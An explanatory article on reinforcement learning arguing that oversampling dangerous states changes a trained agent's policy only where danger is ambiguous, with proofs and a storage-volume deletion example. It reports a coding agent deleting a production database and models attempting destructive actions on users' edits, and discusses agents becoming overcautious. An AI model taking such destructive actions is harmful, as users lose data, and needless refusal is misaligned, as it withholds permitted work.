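# Why oversampling dangerous states changes a reinforcement-learning policy only where danger is ambiguous

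## Training an agent on more danger than it will meet

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program being trained, called the agent, acts in a situation, receives a score for the outcome, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The developer chooses the training situations and can include some kinds more often than they occur in deployment, which is called *oversampling* or enrichment. For example, a coding agent might spend a fifth of its training on jobs where a wrong command destroys somebody's work, though few of its real jobs will be like that. The *training mix* is the share of training episodes given to each kind of situation.

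An agent trained on more danger than it will meet may become overcautious. If one training episode in five was dangerous, it might act as though one real task in five were too, and ask permission for everything or refuse harmless requests. Whether that happens depends less on the proportion of dangerous episodes than on whether the agent can tell dangerous cases from safe ones.

### Deleting a storage volume

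In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software mainly for car rental businesses, and afterwards wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment (Leib 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, ABC News). Railway, the company's infrastructure provider, later restored the data from backups.

A simple version of that decision has two possible situations and two possible actions. An agent has been told to delete a storage volume, a block of disk space that holds files. Either the data on it is replaceable or the volume holds the only copy. The agent can delete the volume immediately or ask the owner first.

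| | Data is replaceable | Volume is the only copy |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | +1 | −100 |
| Ask the owner first | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Share of deployment cases | 999 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share of training cases | 4 in 5 | 1 in 5 |

Asking the owner earns half the reward of a clean deletion because it takes some of the owner's time. The reward for asking is the same in both columns. If the volume turns out to be the only copy, the owner's reply prevents the loss.

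The example has two versions. In version A, a label on the volume shows which kind it is, and the label is always right. In version B, there is no label, and nothing else in the agent's input indicates the kind.

The payoffs are invented, but a large penalty for a lost volume is plausible. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, leaving out any where the user had asked for the destruction. Among the reports that described real harm or a working attack, 39% of the operations were deletions. Where a report made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% of the cases were at least partly unrecoverable. People who lose files are more likely to post about it than people who lose nothing, so these figures are weak evidence of how often agents cause such losses, but they do show that the losses can be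 permanent.

### States, actions and values

The *state* is everything about the current situation that affects what will happen next. The example has two states, "replaceable" and "only copy", and the agent can take the same two *actions* in each. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after an action. A *policy* is the rule, learned in training, that maps what the agent sees to what it does. The agent may not see the whole state.

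Training requires comparing actions, usually by their *action value*. The value of action *a* in state *s*, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the expected total reward after taking that action in that state, which is the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In a long task, the total includes later rewards, so a step that earns nothing by itself can still have a high value if it sets up a success. Deleting a volume is a one-step task, so its action values are the payoffs in the table. *Q*(only copy, delete) is −100, and *Q*(only copy, ask) is +0.5. The best policy picks the action with the highest value in each state. When the agent can see the label, it should therefore delete replaceable volumes and ask about the rest.

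An untrained agent does not know these values and has to estimate them from experience. A simple learning rule for a one-step task is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

where *r* is the reward that has just arrived and α, the learning rate, is a small number that sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and α is 0.1. The first time the agent deletes an only copy, its estimate for that action falls to −10. A second deletion brings it to −19 and a third to −27.1, and with enough repetitions it settles at −100. For longer tasks the method known as Q-learning uses the same rule, but adds to *r* the estimated value of the best action in the state that comes next. Other methods, including many of those that developers use on language models, adjust the policy directly and store no action values. They still push towards actions that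 earn more than the alternatives.

### What the agent sees, and where it keeps what it learns

Version A of the example is *fully observed*, meaning the agent's input determines the state. In version B, which is *partially observed*, the same input can come from both safe and dangerous states. A policy can respond only to its input, so in version B it must treat every volume alike, no matter how long it trains or how good the learning method is.

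Real agents work somewhere between these two versions. A coding agent can read a lot about the machine it runs on, but the text of a command often doesn't show what the command will do. Zhong and colleagues note that the same program can have different effects depending on its arguments and surroundings. In their example, an ordinary build command silently reads the user's login key because the project contains a malicious component. Neither the user nor the agent could tell this from the command itself.

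How the agent stores its estimates also matters. The simplest method is *tabular*, with an independently adjustable value or action for every state. In version A, the table has four entries, one for each pairing of a state with an action. In version B, the agent cannot tell which state it is in, so its table has only two entries, one for deleting and one for asking, and results from both kinds of volume update the same entries.

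Tables quickly become impractical as the number of possible inputs grows. A hundred-word message from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take 10^400 forms, and although nearly all of them are gibberish, no agent will encounter more than a tiny fraction of the rest. Developers therefore use *function approximation*, which computes values or actions from shared parameters instead of storing each one separately. In a neural network, these parameters are numerical weights, often billions of them, and each weight affects the outputs for many inputs. This sharing lets the network respond sensibly to messages that weren't in its training data, but it also means that training on one volume can change the output for another.

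### Why developers oversample danger

Catastrophes are too rare in ordinary episodes for an agent to learn much from them. If only-copy volumes appear in training as often as in deployment, in one episode out of 1,000, the chance that 1,000 training episodes include none is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Even when such a volume does appear, the agent learns the result of deleting it only if it tries deletion. If it chooses deletion half the time, the chance that it never deletes an only copy in 1,000 episodes is about 61%. If one episode in five contained an only copy, the same 1,000 episodes would include about 100 such deletions.

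Some of the failures that worry developers of language models are rarer than one in a thousand. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reran past ChatGPT conversations with the new model writing the final reply, and used software to label the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses these results to forecast about 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 conversation turns. At that rate, a developer sampling ordinary traffic would go through more than 11,000 turns, on average, to find one failure to correct.

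Engineers met the same difficulty in testing. If a tester estimates a failure probability *p* by counting failures in *n* independent trials, the typical relative error is √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)). For a failure that happens once in 1,000 trials, reducing that error to 10% takes roughly 100,000 trials. The standard remedy is *importance sampling*. The tester makes the rare event more common, then weights each result by its true probability divided by its probability in the altered test, so that the estimate still applies to the real world. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats the environment as an adversary that learns which events to cause. Its method matched or beat the accuracy of other methods with orders of magnitude fewer samples. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso,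 Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents two algorithms for tasks with many steps, where earlier versions of importance sampling scale badly.

Both of these works evaluate a finished policy without changing it, but the same technique, including the weights, can be used in training. *FIRE* (2022), a framework for deciding when to move computing jobs between servers near their users, applies Q-learning to simulated failures that occur at a raised rate, and multiplies each correction to the estimates by the true probability divided by the raised one. In the volume example, an only-copy episode would have a weight of 0.001/0.2, or 0.005, and a replaceable one a weight of 0.999/0.8, or about 1.25. The agent would see many more losses, but each would count for much less, so on average the two kinds of episode would affect the estimates in the same proportions as in deployment.

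Oversampling without such weights is simpler, but it raises the worry about side effects. Companies' published accounts of how they train their agents tend to describe the dangerous situations but not how often they were sampled or how they were weighted. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's Codex coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made while the agent was working. OpenAI therefore added a simulated user to the reinforcement learning who made conflicting edits during the task, and rewarded the model for leaving them in place. The card gives no figure for how many episodes contained such edits and mentions no weighting.

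Developers do not want this training to make agents overly cautious. OpenAI wanted the GPT-5.6 models to work more independently without overwriting users' data, and without the extra cautionary instructions that earlier models had needed. Its test places user data where a careless agent would overwrite it, and one score counts a run as a success only if the model both preserves the data and finishes the task. GPT-5.6 Sol matched its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on that combined score and did slightly worse on avoiding overwrites alone.

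A later model, GPT-6 Astra, shows a larger change. OpenAI trained it to take care over consequential actions and to follow a written policy on when to stop for the user's approval. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, where every task still had a safe route to completion. Without the written policy in view, Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9% to zero. We can't tell from these results how much the training mix contributed, because the two models differ in many other ways. The rates also don't measure how often a model stopped to ask when it could safely have gone ahead, which oversampling might make more common.

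### What the claim says

Oversampling danger changes what a trained agent does only where danger is ambiguous. If the agent can tell which situation it is in and can learn a separate action for each, changing how often the situations occur does not change the best action in any of them. In version A, asking earns +0.5, while deleting earns +1 for a replaceable volume and −100 for an only copy. The best policy is to delete replaceable volumes and ask about only copies, however often each occurs. In version B, the agent has to choose a single action for both kinds of volume, so the best action depends on their frequencies. It is to delete in deployment proportions but to ask in training proportions.

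Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because the training mix can matter for reasons unrelated to ambiguity, the most obvious being unfinished training. An agent that has never deleted the only copy of something may not have learned to avoid doing so, even when that copy is clearly labeled.

Danger can be ambiguous because of the agent's input or because of the model that processes it. In version B, the input doesn't show the danger, so no model of any size could separate the cases. In version A, the input includes the label, but a network with shared parameters may still compute nearly the same values for both kinds of volume. The first problem requires a way to get the missing information, such as checking the backup records, while the second requires a better model or better training.

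The two readings of "ambiguous" also differ in what evidence could refute the claim. If the word means only hidden, one good experiment could refute the claim by labelling every dangerous case, oversampling those cases, training to completion, and finding that behaviour in the safe cases shifts. If it also covers blurring, a defender could reply that the network must have blurred the label. That reply needs separate evidence of blurring, such as a test of whether the network can output the label correctly. Otherwise the claim would be true by definition, because any change in behaviour would count as proof that the danger had been ambiguous.

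## Why sampling frequency drops out when every state has its own entry

Version A with a full table has neither kind of ambiguity, and here we can prove that the training mix does not affect which policy is best. The proof is short for one-step tasks and needs one extra idea for longer ones.

### One-step decisions

Let *d*(*s*) be the share of training episodes that begin in state *s*, and π(*a*|*s*) the probability that the policy picks action *a* in that state. In a one-step task, the policy's average reward over the whole training mix is

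Σₛ *d*(*s*) [ Σₐ π(*a*|*s*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) ]

where Σₛ means adding up over all states and Σₐ over all actions. The part in square brackets is the average reward within a single state. Because the entries in a table are independent, the agent can maximise each bracket separately. A bracket is largest when the policy picks only the action with the highest *Q* in that state, or any mixture of the best actions if several tie. Multiplying the bracket by 0.001 or by 0.2 changes how much it adds to the total, but the same action still makes it largest.

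Version A has four policies that always do the same thing in the same state. Their average rewards under the two mixes are:

| Policy | Only copies 1 in 1,000 | Only copies 1 in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete replaceable volumes, ask about only copies | 0.9995 | 0.9 |
| Delete everything | 0.899 | −19.2 |
| Ask about everything | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask about replaceable volumes, delete only copies | 0.3995 | −19.6 |

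The policy in the top row scores highest under both mixes. Policies that choose at random between deleting and asking can't score higher, because their averages are weighted averages of these four. Oversampling changes the order of the runners-up. In the deployment mix, deleting everything comes second, but in the training mix it scores far below asking about everything. This makes no difference to an agent that can read the label, but in version B those two runners-up are the only fixed policies available.

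Oversampling also increases how much a mistake lowers the average reward. Deleting everything earns 0.1005 less reward per episode on average than the best policy when sole copies are 1 in 1,000, and 20.1 less when they are 1 in 5. Training therefore pushes much harder against the mistake in the enriched mix, but towards the same policy.

Kallus (2019), in *More Efficient Policy Learning via Optimal Retargeting*, uses this invariance to learn rules for treating patients or counselling job seekers from past records. Some kinds of people nearly always received the same treatment, so the records contain little evidence about how they would have fared under another. Kallus shifts weight towards people for whom the records do allow a comparison, and proves that any strictly positive weights leave the set of best policies unchanged. The proof requires that the policies under consideration include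 one that picks a best action for every kind of person. Otherwise the weights may matter. An agent in version B fails this condition because it has no policy that is best for both kinds of volume.

### Decisions that lead to other decisions

Longer tasks complicate the argument because the agent's actions affect which states it meets. Suppose for now that the agent in version A has a third action, which is to copy the volume to another disk for a penalty of 0.2. This turns an only copy into a replaceable volume, and the agent then chooses again. An agent that does this will face more replaceable volumes than the developer put into the training mix. The state frequencies now depend on the policy, so we can't hold them fixed while choosing the best action in each state.

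The solution is to give each state a value that already includes everything that can follow from it. The *Bellman optimality equation* defines these values:

*V*∗(*s*) = maxₐ [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *V*∗(*s*′) ]

Here *V*∗(*s*) is the highest expected total reward that any policy can earn starting from state *s*. The expected immediate reward for action *a* is *r*(*s*, *a*), and *P*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) is the probability that the next state will be *s*′, with the sum taken over all possible next states. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expression in brackets is *Q*∗(*s*, *a*), the value of taking action *a* now and acting as well as possible afterwards, and maxₐ gives its highest value over all actions.

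The training share *d*(*s*) does not appear in the equation. The probability *P* describes what follows an action once the agent is in a given state, so starting more episodes in that state doesn't change it.

With γ set to 0.9, deleting a replaceable volume earns 1, asking earns 0.5, and copying before deleting earns −0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.7, so the best action is to delete and *V*∗ is 1. For an only copy, deleting earns −100, while asking still earns 0.5 and copying before deleting still earns 0.7, so the best action is to copy first. Doubling the number of only copies in training would not change any of these figures.

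The equation defines *V*∗ in terms of itself, so the argument also requires the equation to have exactly one solution. *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes from RL Theory, proves this by treating the right-hand side as an operation, *T*, that takes any guess at the values of all the states and returns a new guess by looking one step ahead. If two guesses differ by at most 10 in any state, applying *T* once brings them within 10γ of each other, because *T* multiplies the guessed values by γ. At γ = 0.9, fifty applications reduce a gap of 10 to about 0.05. Repeatedly applying *T* therefore brings every guess closer to the same set of values, which is the only solution. *T* doesn't depend on the training mix, so the mix cannot affect that solution.

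### One policy for every starting state

With a full table, one policy is best from every starting state, which RL Theory describes as somewhat surprising. If different starting states required different policies, the best compromise would depend on how often each state occurred.

A state includes everything that affects what happens next, so what can happen after a state does not depend on where the episode began. Suppose one policy is best for episodes that start in state X, another is best for episodes that start in state Y, and both lead through state Z. The two policies must earn the same from Z onwards. If one earned more, the other could improve by copying its behaviour from that point, so the other wouldn't have been the best policy for its own starting state.

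Let π∗ be a policy that, in every state, picks an action that reaches the maximum in the Bellman equation. Following π∗ for one step from *s* and then receiving the discounted *V*∗ of the next state is worth *V*∗(*s*). The same is true for any number of steps *k*, and as *k* grows, the discount γᵏ shrinks the part that comes after step *k* towards zero. Following π∗ indefinitely is therefore worth *V*∗(*s*) from every state *s*, which is the most that any policy can achieve from there.

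The step back to the training mix is simple. Write *V*^π(*s*) for what a policy π earns starting from *s*. Averaged over the starting states, π falls short of the best possible result by

Σₛ *d*(*s*) [ *V*∗(*s*) − *V*^π(*s*) ]

None of these brackets can be negative, and π∗ makes all of them zero, so π∗ is best under every mix. If a mix gives every state a positive share, the sum can be zero only if every bracket is zero. A policy that is best under such a mix is therefore best from every starting state, and so under every other mix. If several actions tie, there may be more than one best policy, all earning the same return, and the mix could influence which of them training settles on.

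A trained policy is seldom exactly the best one. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) bounds how far a partly trained policy can fall short when the developer trains on one mix of states and cares about another. The bound grows with the largest ratio, across all states, between how often the best policy would visit a state in the mix that matters and how often training starts there. In the original one-step version A, this ratio is 0.999/0.8, or about 1.25, for replaceable volumes and 0.001/0.2, or 0.005, for only copies. The larger ratio sets the bound, so training on a mix where one volume in five is an only copy loosens the guarantee for deployment by about a quarter. If an agent trained in deployment proportions were moved to a company where one volume in five was an only copy, the ratio would be 200. Undersampling a common danger therefore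 weakens the guarantee far more than oversampling a rare one.

### The same result as a linear program

A linear program finds the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum, subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. MIT's *Lecture Note 16* (2004), from a course on decision-making in large systems, uses one to find the best values directly. It works with costs instead of rewards, so lower numbers are better:

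maximise *c*′*J* subject to *TJ* ≥ *J*

*J* lists one number per state, a candidate for the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve from that state. The list *c* contains one positive weight per state, and *c*′*J* is the weighted sum Σₛ *c*(*s*) *J*(*s*). *T* is again the one-step lookahead, but it now picks the action with the lowest cost.

Maximising the cost gives the true values, *J*∗, because the constraint admits only candidates that are at or below *J*∗ in every state. To see why, suppose *J* satisfies the constraint *J* ≤ *TJ*. Applying *T* to both sides preserves the order, so *J* ≤ *TJ* ≤ *T*(*TJ*), and so on, and repeated application leads to *J*∗. Since *J*∗ is itself admissible, it gives the largest weighted sum for any positive weights.

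In version A, the cost of each action is its reward with the sign reversed. The constraints for deleting limit *J*(replaceable) to at most −1 and *J*(only copy) to at most 100. The constraints for asking limit both to at most −0.5. The highest values that satisfy all four constraints are −1 for *J*(replaceable) and −0.5 for *J*(only copy). Weights of 0.999 and 0.001 give that answer, and so do weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A weight of zero on only copies would leave *J*(only copy) undetermined, because it could be −0.5 or −1,000 without changing the weighted sum.

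Researchers call the entries of *c* *state-relevance weights*. These weights make no difference when each state has its own value. When a model has too few parameters for that, they control which states get the most accurate estimates, as de Farias and Van Roy explain in *Approximate Linear Programming for Average-Cost Dynamic Programming*.

### A penalty for leaving a reference policy

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually start with an existing model, the *reference policy* π_ref, and penalise the new policy for moving away from it. Whether sampling a state more often helps its reward outweigh this penalty depends on how the developer applies the penalty.

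The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In state *s* it is

KL(*s*) = Σₐ π(*a*|*s*) log [ π(*a*|*s*) / π_ref(*a*|*s*) ]

which is zero when the two policies behave identically in that state and grows as they move apart. If each unit of distance costs β, the quantity to maximise in each state is Σₐ π(*a*|*s*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) − β KL(*s*). *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the only solution:

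π∗(*a*|*s*) = π_ref(*a*|*s*) exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/β) / *Z*(*s*)

The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability for each action by a factor that rises with the action's value. *Z*(*s*) is the number that makes the resulting probabilities in that state add up to 1.

Substituting the formula for π∗ back into the quantity to maximise gives β log *Z*(*s*) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π∗. The policy doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when π equals π∗, which confirms that π∗ is the best policy. The training mix multiplies the reward and the penalty for a state by the same *d*(*s*), so it doesn't change the balance between them.

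Suppose the reference policy deletes 90% of volumes, whatever the label. With β at 10, the solution deletes about 90.4% of replaceable volumes and 0.04% of only copies. With β at 50, the penalty is so heavy that the agent still deletes about 55% of only copies. Adding more only copies to the training mix would not lower that rate. The developer would have to lower β or start from a safer reference policy.

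The result extends to longer tasks if *Q* includes the penalties that the agent will pay later, as *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) does. The maximum in the Bellman equation gives way to a smoother average:

*V*(*s*) = β log Σₐ π_ref(*a*|*s*) exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/β)

This equation contains no state frequencies either. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that as β falls towards zero, the values approach those of the ordinary problem, provided the reference policy gives every action some probability. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) applies the same equations to a language model, where the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. If the reference model gives a token zero probability, that probability stays at zero however valuable the token would be.

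All this assumes a fixed β. In a single state, penalizing distance from the reference policy has much the same effect as limiting it. *Advanced Policies* (2020) proves that the policy found with a given β is the best of all those no farther from the reference. But a developer who limits the average distance over all training episodes has to find the β that meets the limit, and that β can depend on how often each state is sampled.

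### What the proof assumes

The proof rests on six conditions, and each excludes something that developers actually do or face.

1. Training samples every state. This excludes a mix that leaves some kind of situation out, since nothing then determines what the agent should do there. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, give the exact requirement for tabular policies whose updates use the true action values. The weights on a state's updates, meaning its share of each update times the learning rate, must add up to infinity over an endless run. At a constant learning rate, a fixed share of 1 in 1,000 meets the requirement just as 1 in 5 does. A share that shrinks with the square of the number of updates does not, because its total stays finite and training may stall before it reaches the best action. An agent that has to learn the values from experience must also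 keep trying every action in every state.

2. The outcomes of an action in a given state stay the same. The developer may start more episodes with only copies, but may not change what happens after the agent acts. This excludes simulators that make danger more common by raising the odds that an ordinary command goes wrong.

3. No limit applies across states. The proof lets the agent choose separately in each one, which it can't do if, for example, it may put only ten questions a week to volume owners, or if the developer caps the average risk over all tasks.

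4. Training has converged. The proof identifies the best policy and leaves open how long the agent takes to find it, so it excludes any run that stops early. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, show the difference clearly. Many popular training methods count early and late steps of a task equally, although the theory behind them requires later steps to count for less. With a full table, these mismatched updates still reach the best possible value at any constant step size. The mismatch does affect how fast the remaining error shrinks, and it can speed learning up or slow it down. The mismatch they study comes from discounting and not from oversampled danger, but it too changes how much weight each state gets in training.

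5. Each state's entry is independent. This excludes neural networks, where there may be no policy within the model's reach that is best in every state. In that case, as Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, point out, the weights on the states determine which ones the agent favours. Full independence is more than the argument strictly needs, though. As in the lemma that Kallus proved for one-step decisions, it is enough that the model can represent a best policy and that training finds it. Laroche and Tachet des Combes expect neural networks to be flexible enough for this to be a minor problem in practice, but they offer that as a conjecture.

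6. The agent's input shows the state. This excludes version B, where a single bracket covers both kinds of volume and the frequencies are inside it.

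## When a full table still responds to oversampling

Three of the proof's six conditions can fail even when the agent sees the full state and has a separate table entry for every state and action. These conditions require that outcomes keep their probabilities, that no constraint links the states, and that training runs to completion. If any of them fails, the training mix can change what the agent does.

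### Repeating a situation or repeating an outcome

A developer can make danger more common in at least four ways, only some of which change how often each result follows a given action in a given state.

| What becomes more common | Example | Effect on outcome probabilities within one table entry |
|---|---|---|
| A starting state | More episodes begin with a volume labelled "only copy" | None |
| A whole scenario | More episodes take place on a machine with a failing disk | None if the agent's input shows the scenario, otherwise they shift |
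| A stored experience | The agent learns repeatedly from records of past deletions | None if the choice of records depends only on state and action, but they shift if it depends on the result |
| A hazard inside the environment | The simulator makes ordinary deletions go wrong more often | They shift |

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) oversampled only starting conditions, which were the shape of the track for a simulated racing car and the initial pose for a simulated humanoid. They trained a network on records of how earlier, weaker versions of each agent had failed, used it to predict which starting conditions were risky, and ran the finished agent from those. Anything random that happened after the start kept its natural probability. They needed a median of 33 episodes to find one in which the humanoid fell over, compared with about 110,000 when they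 picked the starting pose at random.

A developer can safely choose starting states based on where the agent has failed before, as long as each episode is run again with new random outcomes. Replaying a recording of the failure is different because the recording always ends the same way.

Suppose in version A, deleting a volume labelled "replaceable" destroys something valuable 0.1% of the time because of a storage fault that the agent cannot predict from anything it sees beforehand. The value of deleting is then 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−100) = 0.899, still better than the 0.5 for asking. Now suppose the agent learns from stored records, and the developer replays the bad deletions 250 times as often as the good ones. Bad deletions then make up 0.25/(0.25 + 0.999), or about 20%, of the replayed deletions, and the agent's estimate for deleting settles at about −19, so it will ask about every replaceable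 volume. If the developer had instead started 250 times as many episodes with replaceable volumes, the estimate would have stayed at 0.899, because good and bad deletions would have increased in the same proportion.

Oversampling by a factor of 250 is far more than is needed to change the agent's choice. Deleting and asking have the same value when about 0.5% of deletions go wrong, so replaying the bad deletions five times as often is enough.

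The values 0.899 and −19 also appeared in the last section as the average rewards for deleting everything under the two training mixes. In version B, they are the values of deleting an unlabelled volume. The arithmetic is the same here because it makes no difference to the agent whether a hidden fact already determines the outcome or chance settles it after the agent acts. An outcome that is unknown at the moment of acting is therefore a form of ambiguity, and this case fits the claim that oversampling matters only where danger is ambiguous. This broad use of "ambiguous" doesn't make the claim true by definition, since a developer can check independently whether the same action in the same state sometimes has different results.

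### Replaying surprising experiences

Few developers would deliberately replay disasters 250 times as often as successes, but a widely used technique can have a milder version of the same effect. Many agents store their past experiences and learn from each one several times, which is called *experience replay*. The original method draws stored experiences at random. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, draw the surprising ones more often. They measure surprise by the error δ, which is the gap between the agent's estimate for an action and what the latest experience suggests it should be. The probability of drawing experience *i* is

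*P*(*i*) = *p*ᵢ^κ / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^κ

where *p*ᵢ is the absolute size of δ plus a small constant, and the sum runs over everything in the memory. If the exponent κ is 0, all experiences are equally likely, and if it is 1, an experience with twice the error comes up twice as often. An Atari-playing agent trained this way beat the same agent with uniform replay on 41 of 49 games.

In a predictable environment, the extra attention fades once it has done its work. When the estimate for deleting an only copy has reached −100, another such deletion produces no error and the agent rarely draws it again. Chance outcomes stay surprising however much the agent learns. If deletion goes wrong 0.1% of the time and the agent holds the correct estimate of 0.899, a good deletion is off by about 0.1 and a bad one by about 101. The agent therefore goes on drawing the bad ones too often, which drags the estimate down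 until the two kinds of experience pull equally hard in opposite directions:

0.999 (1 − *Q*)^(1+κ) = 0.001 (100 + *Q*)^(1+κ)

On each side, the first number is how often the outcome really happens. The error is raised to the power 1 + κ, where the 1 comes from the size of the correction and the κ from the extra draws. The equation assumes that the agent keeps its measure of surprise up to date, and it ignores the small constant. With κ at 0, the solution is the true value, 0.899. With κ at 0.6, which Schaul and colleagues chose for this form of the method, the solution is −0.33, and the agent draws bad deletions about 13 times as often as they happened. Since asking is worth 0.5, the agent now asks about replaceable volumes when it should delete them. It replays bad deletions more often because their penalties are large, even though no one told it to focus on disasters.

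Schaul and colleagues recognise the problem and say that prioritising changes the solution the estimates converge to, even if the policy and the mix of states stay fixed. Their remedy is to multiply each correction by a weight,

*w*ᵢ = (1 / (*N* *P*(*i*)))^ρ

where *N* is the number of stored experiences. At ρ = 1 the weights cancel the uneven sampling completely. They begin with ρ at 0.4 and raise it steadily, reaching 1 only at the end of training, on the theory that a small bias does little harm while everything else is still changing. In the deletion example, the estimate would settle at about 0.37 if ρ stayed at 0.4, and it would rise above the value of asking when ρ reached about 0.5. An agent whose training stopped before that point would still be asking too often.

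The Atari experiments also clipped every reward and error to between −1 and 1. Clipping would limit the distortion here, but it would also penalize losing an only copy no more than losing a point. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same priorities and gradual correction for training language models.

Developers can also choose the important experiences by hand. In *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay*, Kompella, Walsh and colleagues (2022) keep separate stores of the steps that led up to particular events, such as one car passing another in a racing simulator, and take a fixed share of every training batch from each store. They illustrate the risk with an action that leads to either of two end states with equal probability, only one of which counts as an event. If memory held only this action and half of each batch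 came from the event store, the agent would see the event 75% of the time instead of 50%.

Kompella and colleagues derive a weight that removes the bias, and note that an environment without chance outcomes needs no correction. In their tests, where outcomes were mildly random, they relied on storing longer histories before each event, which brings in more cases where the event didn't follow. They warn that a correction like the one in prioritized replay might slow learning.

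### Undoing the change with weights

A simulator can even make the hazard itself more frequent, as long as the learning rule corrects for the change. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) study events that occur regardless of what the agent does, such as the failure of a link in a telephone or data network. The agent corrects for the higher rate at every step, using the weights described in the first section.

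For the faulty storage system, raising the hazard from 0.001 to 0.2 gives failed deletions a weight of 0.005 and successful ones a weight of about 1.249. The estimate for deleting then settles at 0.2 × 0.005 × (−100) + 0.8 × 1.249 × 1, which is again 0.899. Frank and colleagues prove that with a full table the estimates converge to the true values.

Their algorithm also picks the simulated hazard rate, by comparing how much the rare and the ordinary outcomes each contribute to the value of a state. Failed deletions contribute 0.1 in absolute terms and successful ones 0.999, so the algorithm would make about 9% of deletions fail. In a simulated network joining ten North American cities, it raised the failure rate of each link from once in 1,460 days to about once in 54. Ordinary learning at the natural failure rate reached the same value, but much more slowly. The values came from a simple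 approximation instead of a table. The test shows that the weights preserve the estimates, but not how well they work while a policy is changing, because the agent followed a fixed rule for building links.

*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) does change the policy. The method applies one importance weight to each whole episode, while a second process adjusts the simulator to make the training signal less noisy. Under some technical assumptions, Ciosek and Whiteson prove that training reaches a policy that no small change could improve. The proof covers any simulator settings that leave every event possible, and a poor choice among them only slows training.

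Ciosek and Whiteson tested their method on a version of mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In 1% of episodes, the landscape was shifted sideways and all penalties were 1,000 times as large. In one version of the test, the agent received an extra input identifying the kind of episode and had separate parameters for each kind. Their method raised the share of rare episodes to about 80% and learned to handle them, but it progressed more slowly on the ordinary ones. The same learning method without oversampling improved only on ordinary episodes, and its overall score hardly changed because the rare penalties dominated the score.

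In another version, the agent couldn't tell the two kinds of episode apart and had to find one policy for both. The method then raised the share of rare episodes to about 90%. The weights are essential in this case because the best compromise depends on how common the rare episodes actually are. Without them, the agent would learn a policy suited to a world where nine in ten episodes are dangerous.

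Weighting whole episodes has practical limits. *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that OFFER needs a full model of the environment's probabilities to calculate the weights, and that they can become unstable if the altered setting affects anything after the first state. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the simulator raises the hazard at each step from 0.001 to 0.2. About 95% of real episodes would pass without a failure, but only about one in 70,000 simulated episodes would, and each of those would have a weight of about 67,000. Nearly everything the agent learns about normal operation would therefore depend on a few episodes. An agent that updates its table one step at a time mostly avoids this problem, because each update needs only that step's weight.

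### A risk limit shared by every state

In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the agent earns as much reward as it can while keeping some other average, such as its failure rate, within a limit. The developer sets one limit for all states together, so taking more risk in one state leaves less room for risk in the others. The agent therefore cannot choose its action in each state independently.

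Suppose an agent's jobs are accurately labeled "routine" or "hazardous". In either kind, it can work fast for a reward of +1 or slowly for +0.5. Working slowly never causes a failure, while working fast causes one in 0.1% of routine jobs and 5% of hazardous ones. The average failure rate may not exceed 0.2%.

If 1% of jobs are hazardous, the agent can work fast in all of them, because the average risk is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.149%, which is below the 0.2% limit. If half the jobs are hazardous, the same policy exceeds the limit by a factor of more than ten. The agent then does best to work fast in routine jobs first, where it earns the same reward at a fiftieth of the risk. Working fast in all the routine jobs contributes 0.05% to the average risk, and the remaining 0.15% lets the agent work fast in only 6% of hazardous jobs. The change in the mix of jobs has therefore changed the best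 policy, even though the agent can see every state and the probability of each outcome in each state is the same.

The limit acts like a penalty on each failure, and the share of hazardous jobs determines the size of the penalty. When 1% of jobs are hazardous, the limit has no effect and the penalty is zero. When 50% are hazardous, the penalty is 10 units of reward per failure. The expected penalty for working fast in a hazardous job is then 5% × 10 = 0.5, which exactly equals the reward the agent gains by doing so.

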